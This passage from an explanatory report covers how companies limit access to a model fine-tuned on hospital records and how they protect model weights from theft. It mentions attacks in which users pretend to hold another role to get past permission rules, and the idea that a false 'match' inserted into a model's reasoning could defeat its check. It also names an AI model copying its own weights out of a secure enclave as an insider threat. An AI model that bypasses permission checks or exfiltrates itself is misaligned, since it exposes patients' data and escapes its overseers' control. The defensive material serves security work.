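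A clean result is evidence only about the prompts and settings that the testers tried, and a better attack may still succeed later. Testing reduces accuracy far less than differential privacy does, because it leaves M unchanged, but the company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes M. The tests can also require substantial computing. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took the equivalent of 394 days on a single graphics processor.

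The result might justify different labels for different kinds of access. Someone with the weights can calculate probabilities, switch off every filter and keep trying in private. A customer who sees only text has fewer options, and the company can watch for suspicious requests. The hospital could reasonably let customers query M after a clean test while limiting the weights to the people on L, though Ahmed and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious even about allowing those queries.

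### Removal and retraining

To remove a deleted record's influence from M, the company can fine-tune B again on what remains of D. The new model contains nothing from the deleted record if no copy survives elsewhere in the training data and nobody used the record to choose the other data or the settings. Every other method either gives a weaker guarantee or adds noise that reduces accuracy.

Because the company kept B, it has to repeat only the fine-tuning. If the record had been in B's own training data, B's developer would have to train B again, which would cost vastly more. Even a cheap retraining becomes a burden if patients withdraw every week. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that companies may then save up the changes and retrain rarely, while the old model keeps exposing data that people no longer have permission to use. Retraining also does not change copies of the old M that have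 already left the company.

Machine unlearning is meant to get a similar result by adjusting M's existing weights, without the new training run. Unless the method comes with a mathematical proof, the company can check it only by testing the adjusted model. The hospital would then rely on the same kind of evidence as in output testing, with the added doubt that the adjustment may have hidden the record instead of removing it.

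If the hospital withdraws all of D, retraining means fine-tuning B on an empty dataset, which gives back B. The company then loses everything it gained from the hospital's records. A company that expects such withdrawals has a reason to keep restricted data out of the shared weights from the start, for example by letting the model look up records when a permitted user asks a question.

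## Can one model serve users with different permissions?

The company would not have to restrict M as a whole if M gave each user only the information that user may see. Suppose the company wants one assistant for all its staff. Researchers on the hospital's list L could ask about D, the finance department about contracts, and everyone about holidays. In a file store, D and the contracts are separate files with separate access lists. Once the company trains a single model on both, the same weights are used to answer every question, and there are no separate files whose permissions can be checked. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Permissioned LLMs* that an organisation's access controls can break down completely when this happens.

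The easiest way to enforce different permissions is to write the rules into the model's instructions. However, the model may misapply them, and a user's prompts may cause it to ignore them. Researchers have tried building stronger controls into the document search, the choice of weights, the model's internal activations and its reasoning before it answers.

### Filtering before retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Permission-aware retrieval restricts that search. The company stores each passage with a copy of its source's access list. When someone asks a question, the program takes the person's identity from the login, never from the prompt, and searches only the passages that this person may read. With ℓ(d) again as the list of people who may read d, the model receives

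the k best matches for the question in {d : u ∈ ℓ(d)}

where u is the user. The order of the steps matters. If the program found the k best matches first and then removed the forbidden ones, a user might get nothing although a permitted passage further down would have answered the question. The gap could also reveal that restricted documents on the subject exist.

If the model's weights contain nothing restricted, no prompt can make it repeat a restricted passage it never received. The company should therefore put B, not M, behind the search. If the hospital withdrew D, the company could delete the records from the store without retraining anything. The remaining risks are ordinary administrative ones. The copied access list may be out of date, or a permitted researcher may save a summary in a shared folder without giving it D's label.

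One test gives a rough idea of how much accuracy permitted users lose when documents are filtered. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with filtering on two sets of reading questions, using document titles as permission labels. With filtering, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy compared with the original models. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost nothing on one set and 21 points on the other.

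Retrieval works less well for questions about a whole collection. A researcher who wants to find out which treatments fail most often needs thousands of D's records, but the search returns only a handful. A company that wants a model to learn such patterns has to train on the restricted data and control access to the result.

### Separate components for each domain

Jayaraman and colleagues divide the data into security domains, each a set of records that require the same credentials. They train a separate adapter on each domain, which is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. When user u logs in, the surrounding system looks up the set of domains S_u that u may access and attaches it to every question. The user cannot change it. The model then answers with

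W(S_u) = the union of W_s for all s in S_u

plus any weights that belong to no domain. Here W_s stands for the weights trained on domain s. By their definition, enforcement is correct if every answer to every user comes from those weights alone. An auditor could verify this from a record of which adapters the system loaded, without judging a single answer.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested the approach on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the published version of their paper covers five public datasets. Their measure, access advantage, is how much better the model performs on a domain the user may access than on domains the user may not. A high value indicates that the adapters are separate, but it doesn't measure the rate of leakage.

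Li, Liu and colleagues compared separate components with one model fine-tuned on everything to estimate how much usefulness was lost. Across three models, separation lowered scores by 3 to 10 points on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and by 2 to 12 points on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They also reported that users without permission still got many answers right, but the system had sent those users to the original model or to a component for another domain. The right answers could have come from general training or guessing, so they don't show that a restricted component leaked, although the researchers treated them as a weakness of the method.

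*AC-LoRA* (2025) also keeps one adapter per restricted dataset, and selects among the permitted ones by their similarity to the question. FlexOlmo, from the American research institute Ai2, uses much larger components that different data owners can train without sharing their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the procedure:

1. Ai2 trains a model on public data and gives every owner a copy.
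2. Each owner duplicates part of that model, called an expert, and trains the duplicate on its own data beside the frozen original. Because all the experts learn to work with the same original, they can later work with each other.
3. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that describes what its expert is good for.
4. Ai2 joins the experts and uses those lists as a router, which decides how much each expert contributes to each word fragment.

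For an input x, the output of a layer is

y = Σ wᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ is expert i, wᵢ is the router's weight for it, and the sum covers only the few experts with the highest weights. Removing an expert removes its term from the sum, and nobody has to retrain the rest. The company could do this for each request, leaving out the expert trained on D whenever the user is not on L.

Shi and colleagues combined the public model with experts for seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, that stood in for closed data. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller experiment with three experts besides the public one, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice as much compute as FlexOlmo, and 46.3 with the same amount. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks.

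The team also tried to extract training text from the mathematics expert. They gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents and made ten attempts at each. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from the combined model and 1.6% from the expert alone, compared with 0.1% from a public model not trained on them. These figures apply when the expert is loaded, so they matter if a user is allowed to query D's expert but not to read D. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

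Removal may be slightly less complete than the design suggests. In an optional last step, the owners pick public documents that resemble their closed data, and Ai2 uses them to adjust the whole router. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining router entries still reflect that adjustment, which is an indirect flow of the kind Denning described. A company that has promised the hospital complete removal should skip the step or repeat it without D.

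### When a user holds two permissions

Many people belong to more than one domain. Jayaraman and colleagues propose three designs for serving them. Activate loads the adapters for the user's domains. Merge combines existing adapters into one. Union trains a new adapter on the domains' pooled data. Union can require training many adapters because ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, although a company needs only the combinations that its users hold.

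Merging adapters avoids that training but may degrade what each one learned. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain average of two or three adapters with a more elaborate method that averages their directions and sizes separately. Both methods did equally badly, with the merged models answering only about 0.5% (Llama) or 1.2% (Mistral) of the test questions correctly. Scores that low provide little evidence of how much knowledge survives merging.

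In the same study, a membership inference test distinguished a merged model's own domains from others somewhat better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing). The team took this as a warning against relying on the method for strict isolation, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high score on such a test as a sign that the separation works. Both readings make sense, because the score shows that a loaded component changes the model's behaviour. Access control requires that change, but it also lets a user infer something about the component's training data.

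A harder problem arises when the components work together well. Suppose D contains visit dates and diagnoses but no names, and the company's expenses file lists trial volunteers by name with the dates they travelled to the hospital. If a researcher is allowed to use both and both components are loaded, the model could match the dates and tell the researcher which volunteer has which illness, although neither the hospital nor the finance department agreed to reveal that.

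Formal checks would not catch this, because the answer uses only weights from permitted domains and so counts as correct enforcement under Jayaraman and colleagues' definition. Intersecting the two access lists doesn't help either, because the researcher is on both. Permission-aware retrieval has the same weakness whenever a search returns passages from both sources.

None of these studies measured how often a model draws such conclusions. The closest evidence comes from FlexOlmo. On nine multiple-choice tests, the public model averaged 68.7, and the seven experts each scored lower alone, with the best at 64.7. Together they averaged 70.8. Combined components can therefore do things none can do alone, but the tests covered general ability and did not involve secrets.

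The company could forbid the combination of D and the expenses file, much as it might forbid people to approve models they trained. Someone would first have to notice that the pair is dangerous, and ten domains have 45 pairs. The researcher could also get around the ban by loading one component at a time and matching the dates by hand. To stop that, the company would need a rule based on what each person has already used, like the Chinese Wall, so that anyone who has used D loses access to the expenses file. Such a rule is practical only if nobody needs both for their work.

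### Steering the model's activations

Sometimes a user is allowed to see only part of a document. A nurse may need to know a patient's medication but have no right to see the home address in the same record. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that conventional access control determines whether the model can see the record, but not what the model does with it. Two recent methods let the model read everything and then alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

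Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces visibly different activations under different permissions. They run sample questions under each permission and average the activations in a few middle layers, which gives an "anchor" for that permission. For a new question, the system measures how far the activation h is from the user's anchor c_p. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the system replaces h with

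h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h)

The first added term pulls the activation towards the user's own anchor, and the second pushes it away from the anchors c_j of permissions the user lacks. The team used α = 0.6 and β = 0.02. The method requires no training.

Permit, Sun and colleagues' method, does involve a little. They noticed that adding a permission to the prompt changes the activations mainly in a few directions: in Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit therefore learns a matrix R that picks out a small number of relevant directions, and a separate adjustment for each permission k:

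z = Rh

h′ = h + αRᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z)

The adjustment W_k, b_k changes only the part of h that lies in those directions. The additional weights are about 0.002% of the model.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Five departments | Four medical-system roles with four levels each |
| Data | 11,000 synthetic business questions | About 16,000 documents |
| Models | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
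| Leakage with no rules | 2.5–4.7% | 97% |
| Leakage with rules in the prompt | 1.8–3.3% | 9.0% and 42.2% |
| Leakage with steering | 0.5–0.9% | 0.0% and 2.5% |
| Leakage under attack, rules in the prompt | 28–31% | 14.0% (Llama only) |
| Leakage under attack, steering | 8–10% | 1.0% (Llama only) |

The two sets of leakage figures are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues counted restricted terms in the answers, and ordinary questions rarely produced any, even when the model had no rules. Sun and colleagues put the restricted details in the prompt and asked about them. For Zhang and colleagues' method, the figures for attacks in which users pretended to have another role are more informative. These attacks worked about 90% of the time when the model had no rules.

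Steering did not make the models much less useful. With Llama, Permit's answers contained about as many of the permitted facts as answers produced with the rules in the prompt, and with Qwen they contained far more (an accuracy score of 0.80 compared with 0.54). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemma satisfied permitted requests somewhat less well when steered than when given written rules, and answers took 10 to 25% longer than with no access control.

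A 9% success rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a persistent attacker also learns from failures, and Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker can ask unlimited questions. Their tests covered only single questions, not long conversations, and they list aggregation across departments as a possible failure. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present Permit as an addition to existing access controls.

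### Training the model to check authorisation

Chain-of-Authorization makes the permission check part of the model's written reasoning. The system adds the user's permission labels to the instructions and labels every retrieved document and available tool. Before answering, the model must write down which permission the request requires, which permissions the user holds, and whether they match. Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of users with the right permission, the wrong permission and no permission.

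The tests covered three models and five datasets with between 3 and 1,234 permission labels. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy for permitted users ranged from 1.5 points higher to 10.3 points lower, with the largest loss on MMLU.

The team then tried eight ways of getting round the check on the WMDP questions, from fake expert endorsements to an automated search for better prompts. No attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time against Llama and Mistral. Qwen3-1.7B was as resistant to users with the wrong permission, but users with no permission succeeded in 6.5% of attempts without any attack and in up to 9.1% with one.

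In another experiment, the team inserted a false "mismatch" into the reasoning for permitted users, and refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The model's answer evidently depends on the decision written in its reasoning, which suggests that an attacker might also succeed by inserting a false "match".

If the system knows which label a request requires and which labels the user holds, ordinary code can compare them without error, so the model doesn't need to. The difficult part is deciding which label a request requires. In one of their comparisons, Li, Liu and colleagues used a small separate classifier to do this. It reduced accuracy for permitted users by less than 2.5 points with three labels, but by 13 to 14 points with 57. A check outside the model is therefore still inexact if it relies on a guessed label.

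*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting a model to refuse forbidden requests. Models received plain-English questions about a database and had to either write a query in SQL, the usual database language, or deny access. The study used 233 databases from two collections, Spider and BIRD, each with four roles ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. One approach put the rules in the prompt, another had a second language model check the first one's query against the rules, and the third fine-tuned the model on examples from Spider. The scores below combine the share of forbidden requests the model refused with the share of its refusals that were justified, and 1 is perfect.

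| Model | Spider: prompt | Spider: checker | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: prompt | BIRD: checker | BIRD: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the separate check helped every model here, especially the weaker ones. It also helped permitted users, raising GPT-4o-mini's share of correct queries on Spider from 42% to 68%. With examples in the prompt, however, adding the checker made GPT-4o-mini's refusals worse on both collections, from 0.83 to 0.78 on Spider.

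Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider but carried over poorly to BIRD, whose databases and rules are more complex. The fine-tuned Mistral let through 7% of forbidden requests on Spider and 19% on BIRD, while GPT-4o-mini with a checker let through 14% on Spider and 5% on BIRD. All three approaches did worse as the access rules grew longer, and the checker's score on BIRD fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones. The main experiments used ordinary questions and did not include deliberate attempts to get round the rules.

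Klisura and colleagues marked the answers with a program that compares the tables and columns a query uses with those the role may see. The program doesn't make the kind of mistake they were measuring. A company with the same rules could keep every forbidden column from the user by running the program on each query or letting the database enforce its own permissions. Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are unusually clear and that real ones are often incomplete or ambiguous. In those cases, a language model might contribute something that a database can't.

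### Outside the model or inside it?

The advantage of enforcing permissions outside the model is that people can check the enforcement exactly. A retrieval filter or component loader decides what to allow based on identities and labels, so a solver of the kind AWS uses could examine every possible request. If a user sees too much, someone can find and correct the wrong entry.

Enforcement inside the model is measured as a percentage on a set of test prompts, and these measurements have the same limits as extraction tests on M. A system that leaks nothing in 1,000 independent tests may still have a true leakage rate of about 0.3%.

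But an exact check depends on accurate and sufficiently detailed labels. The finance department may be allowed to read a hospital letter for its billing code, but one sentence in the letter may mention a patient's HIV status. A filter that works on whole documents must either release that sentence or withhold the letter. If B learned something dangerous from the public web, there is no document to filter and no component to unload. Such cases require judging the content itself, which a model can do at a larger scale than people can.

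This is an argument for using both the filter and the model's own check, provided that the model can only refuse access. The filter first decides which documents and components the user may have, and the model can then withhold some of that material. If a user gets the model to stop refusing, they still receive only what the filter had already released to them. If the model could also grant access, one successful prompt could open any domain.

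In the invented case, the company could serve B to everyone and load a D-trained expert only for people on L who are doing research. The customer abroad would get a product that contains nothing from the hospital, so the dispute over M's label would not affect that sale. This requires users to reach the model only through the company's own program, because anyone who copies the files can load the D-trained expert regardless of their permissions.

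## How are model weights kept from being stolen?

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids both the owner's permission checks and the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The report also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered.

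### Five kinds of attacker, five security levels

Much of the vocabulary of weight security comes from that report. Its team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 attack vectors (methods that bring a thief closer to the weights). The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated data or networks, physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

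The experts then estimated the chance that each of five kinds of attacker would succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND defined five security levels, each describing the protection a company needs against one of these kinds of attacker. Higher levels require more independent layers of security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
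|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, login with a second factor, basic staff training | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an insider threat programme | 2 |
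| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, encryption during use, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting past each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in four and eight would let through one in 256. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but an administrator who controls the accounts, logs and keys could defeat three of them at once.

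Strong protection in one category also doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

The scores behind the levels are expert opinions, not measured success rates. The experts largely agreed on the weaker attackers and on the contents of SL1 and SL2, but disagreed much more about state attackers. RAND thought its estimates might be too low, because most advanced attacks never become public and a state that has built an attack tool can reuse it with little extra effort.

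### The current standards

RAND presented its 2024 benchmarks as a rough guide, not a complete standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is closer to a checklist. It has 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to twelve months, though it may take longer.

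The March 2026 SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts the same catalogue to defend against much stronger attackers. It assumes these attackers can mount operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as buildings and special chips. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

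RAND leaves each owner to decide which level a model needs. For M, the most likely thieves are criminals who want patient data and employees who want to take their work to a competitor, so SL3 is a reasonable target. If B's developer had published B openly, guarding copies of B would be pointless, but M would still need protection because it may have memorised data from D.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

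RAND lists extra copies of the weights with weaker protection as one of its 38 attack vectors. Many other controls also require first moving all the weights onto a few monitored systems, since a company can't monitor a copy it has forgotten. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, said in a talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

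The weight controls in RAND's security guide include regular backups, so that a company can recover if the original is lost or damaged, but each backup is another file to steal. In the AWS example, a backup of M in a second bucket would need a key policy as strict as the one for the original. If an administrator left the default policy in place, the engineer could download the backup.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is very low, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought that cutting access that far was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

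A company can avoid much of this dispute if most staff fine-tune and test M only through a program that returns the results and never the weights. Dozens of people could then work on M while only a handful could read the weights. The program would need careful review because everyone's access would depend on it.

### Vetting and dual authorisation

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The SL5 draft divides all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Every candidate fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Custodians also accept restrictions on what they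 may do after leaving.

A private employer can vet staff using only sources legally open to it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a nation-state and suggest that companies may need the government's help. Monitoring current employees also matters, because a check at hiring can't detect someone who is blackmailed three years later. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether privacy laws in US states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they have in mind.

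Dual authorisation limits what one employee can do alone. In the SL5 draft, at least one of the two people who approve an action involving weights must be a custodian. A company can enforce dual approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone, or by using software that waits for a second approval. A split key is harder to bypass, because an administrator might be able to edit the approval software.

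The rule stops both a lone insider and an outsider who has stolen one person's login. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. For M, the company would have to require two people to change the key policy as well as to download the file. Otherwise one administrator could change who may decrypt the file and then take it.

### Approved code in weight enclaves

In the AWS example, the engineer could write a serving program and have SageMaker give it M's weights. Thiergart and colleagues prevent this by keeping sensitive weights in weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that run only code that reviewers have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

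The enclaves sit within a larger internal network that has no connection to the outside world. Researchers can try out new code more freely in the larger network, on confined machines with few privileges, and AI models can run experiments there with code they have written. But people who study how a model works internally need the weights, so each new program they write must be tested and signed before it runs.

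The buildings follow US standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Doors open one at a time to stop people from slipping in behind someone else, and wireless devices are banned. Only custodians may enter unescorted, and at least two must be present. A spy could extract information from the racks' electromagnetic emissions, so metal enclosures around the racks reduce the power of those emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

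Isolation makes theft much harder but not impossible, and RAND lists digital access to disconnected networks among its attack vectors. Isolation also rules out most of the company's business, because the public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network. The company could use M internally but could not sell it to the customer abroad. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for AI companies that are close to automating their own research, for which a model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. RAND's version of SL5 made an exception for models in commercial use, but RAND said that serving them securely would require new hardware.

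### Encryption during use

Like a program that trains on D, the accelerator (the specialised chip that does a model's calculations) has to work with decrypted numbers. On an ordinary server, an attacker who controls the host computer may be able to read them from memory.

The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing, with its hardware-isolated memory, was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. The SL5 draft sets out a stricter procedure:

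1. The weights reach the accelerator encrypted.
2. The accelerator locks the host out of the relevant memory.
3. It decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the results before the host regains access.

Data passing between accelerators must be encrypted too. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips don't protect it adequately. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, depends on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and the makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Chip designers have to include these protections before manufacturing begins, so a company that wants them must start negotiating years in advance.

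### A physical limit on outgoing data

A thief who has beaten all these controls still has to move a very large file. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware at the edge of each enclave to limit how fast data can leave, even if nobody has noticed the attack. For a file of S bytes and a limit of r bits per second, the minimum time is

t = 8S / r

Transferring one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

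| Size of the weights | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.5 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 463 days |

These times assume the thief uses the whole connection, which would interrupt everyone else's work and probably attract attention. If the thief could use only a tenth of the capacity unnoticed, copying one terabyte at the slowest rate would take about two and a half years.

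A thief could also be faster than the table shows. A compressed copy a quarter of the size may still work well, and would take 23 days to steal instead of 93. If the company keeps M in two enclaves, each with its own connection, a thief inside both could take half the file from each and finish in half the time. The limit also gives little protection to small models. If M is a 16-gigabyte file, stealing it takes only a day and a half, even at the slowest rate in the table.

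The draft does not set a rate because the right one depends on the model's size and how much data the enclave legitimately needs to send. At six bytes per word, 1 megabit per second carries about 20,000 English words a second. If each user receives 50 words a second, that connection can serve about 400 people at once, which would be plenty for a research group but far too few for a popular product.

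The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers or sending only a short plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

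The limit applies to any thief, including an AI model that tries to copy itself to another system. Thiergart and colleagues count such models as an insider threat, though the first version of the draft has no measures designed specifically for them. However, the limit does not stop distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers, because the enclave is supposed to release those answers. To counter distillation, RAND's SL3 restricts how many queries one account can make.

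### Composition attacks

Signing every program does not protect the weights if an attacker can combine approved operations in a harmful order. Suppose an accelerator accepts two signed operations, both needed to run M. One copies data between areas of the accelerator's memory, and the other sends the contents of an output area to the host. An attacker who controls the host might use the first to copy the weights into the output area and the second to send them there, and the accelerator would accept both because their signatures are valid.

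Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current systems have no mechanism to prevent it. A rule that checks each operation separately will miss the attack, just as it would let the same engineer train M and then approve it.

Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences against composition attacks, in which the host rearranges operations to leak data. The first is for the accelerator's built-in software to check that operations run in an approved sequence. A research design called Ascend-CC does this, but a company would need the chip maker to build it in. The second is for the company to merge many small operations into a larger one and verify that the whole cannot leak data. This leaves the host fewer operations to rearrange but makes the company's software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either defence is practical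 for training, everyday use and research on a model's internals. If a composition attack succeeds, the limit on outgoing data still slows the thief.

### What companies promise and who checks

The public knows much less about what AI companies actually do. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework that tied safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND's 2024 report noted that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

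Sella Nevo, that report's lead author, found the commitments still inadequate in 2025 (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave them open to theft by criminal syndicates and insiders. OpenAI's framework made no commitment to specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo's criticism applies to the versions then in force, including the one that had replaced OpenAI's 2023 framework, and either company may have changed its commitments since.

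A framework also describes only what a company intends to do. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and others well behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment, because companies don't publish their levels. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind later contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

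In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect self-regulation to produce the weakest and most uneven security, because each company chooses its own practices. Under their strictest alternative, the government would approve security plans, inspect sites, protect whistleblowers and test security by trying to break in, but this would also place the heaviest burden on companies.

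These checks provide different kinds of evidence. An auditor who reads M's security plan can confirm that downloads are supposed to need two approvals, while a tester who tries to download M with one stolen login can find out whether that rule is enforced. The SL5 draft relies on weaker evidence than either, because it lets a company's own security chief certify a building. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

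### The cost, and whether it is worth paying

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice. Costs rise steeply above SL2, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the measures that would slow research and make collaboration harder.

The SL5 draft might prevent companies from training one model across distant sites. Such training usually requires machines to exchange updates constantly, but under the draft each enclave must be in a single building complex, no network may link two enclaves directly, and any transfer that exceeds the outgoing limit must travel on an encrypted disk. The draft's one suggestion, which is speculative, is a form of training that exchanges updates by disk once a day. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to use instead.

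Staffing is another constraint. Thiergart argued that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs many people who are not US citizens. She also argued that dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much, and doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to remote data centres.

Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a determined, highly capable state. He estimated that building facilities that could do both would cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommended developing the tools first and deciding later whether to use them, to avoid slowing research in the meantime.

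Some experts doubt that even this would work. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It recorded one view that no system could ever significantly hinder the most capable states, while some experts thought SL3 would be enough against everyone. RAND also warned that a company has a much harder task if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against it. The attacks RAND lists include armed break-ins and military takeover, which software cannot prevent.

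These doubts are a reason not to rely on permanent secrecy, but stricter controls are still useful. The most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, while criminals, insiders and less determined state groups are far more numerous. A control that stops only these more numerous attackers still prevents many thefts. Thiergart similarly argued that no design could indefinitely contain an AI system far more capable than people, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

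For M, a central store, a strict key policy, two approvals and a hardened interface cost little compared with the harm if patient records leaked. A shielded building with no internet connection would cost far more than M could earn, and the company couldn't sell M from it.

### Algorithmic insights

A competitor might not need the weights if it knew how the company had made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so stolen techniques could save a rival years of work.

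Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and several people's memories at the same time. Limiting transfer speeds also does less to protect an insight, because it can take up very little data. At 1 megabit per second, stealing a terabyte takes 93 days, but stealing a thousand bytes of code takes 8 milliseconds. Someone who has read the code can also explain it to others without copying any files.

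Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, which build on the levels for weights. The specialists they consulted rated human methods as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, even amateurs. Employees may also give away too much in a conference talk or a casual conversation, without any attacker involved.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method and few systems store it. At the third level, this involves formally classifying information, separating network areas and running a programme against insider threats. The top two levels may require isolated offices and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than weight security does, because they affect everyday conversations as well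 as file access. Researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's unfinished work.

A company can therefore choose different levels for its weights and its insights. In the invented case, the method for cleaning D and fine-tuning B on it might be worth protecting from competitors, but the team that improves M has to share it internally. The company could keep the full instructions in one restricted document and give contractors only the parts they need. If the engineer later joins a competitor, only a confidentiality agreement protects what they remember.

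## What decides who may run, sell or release a model?

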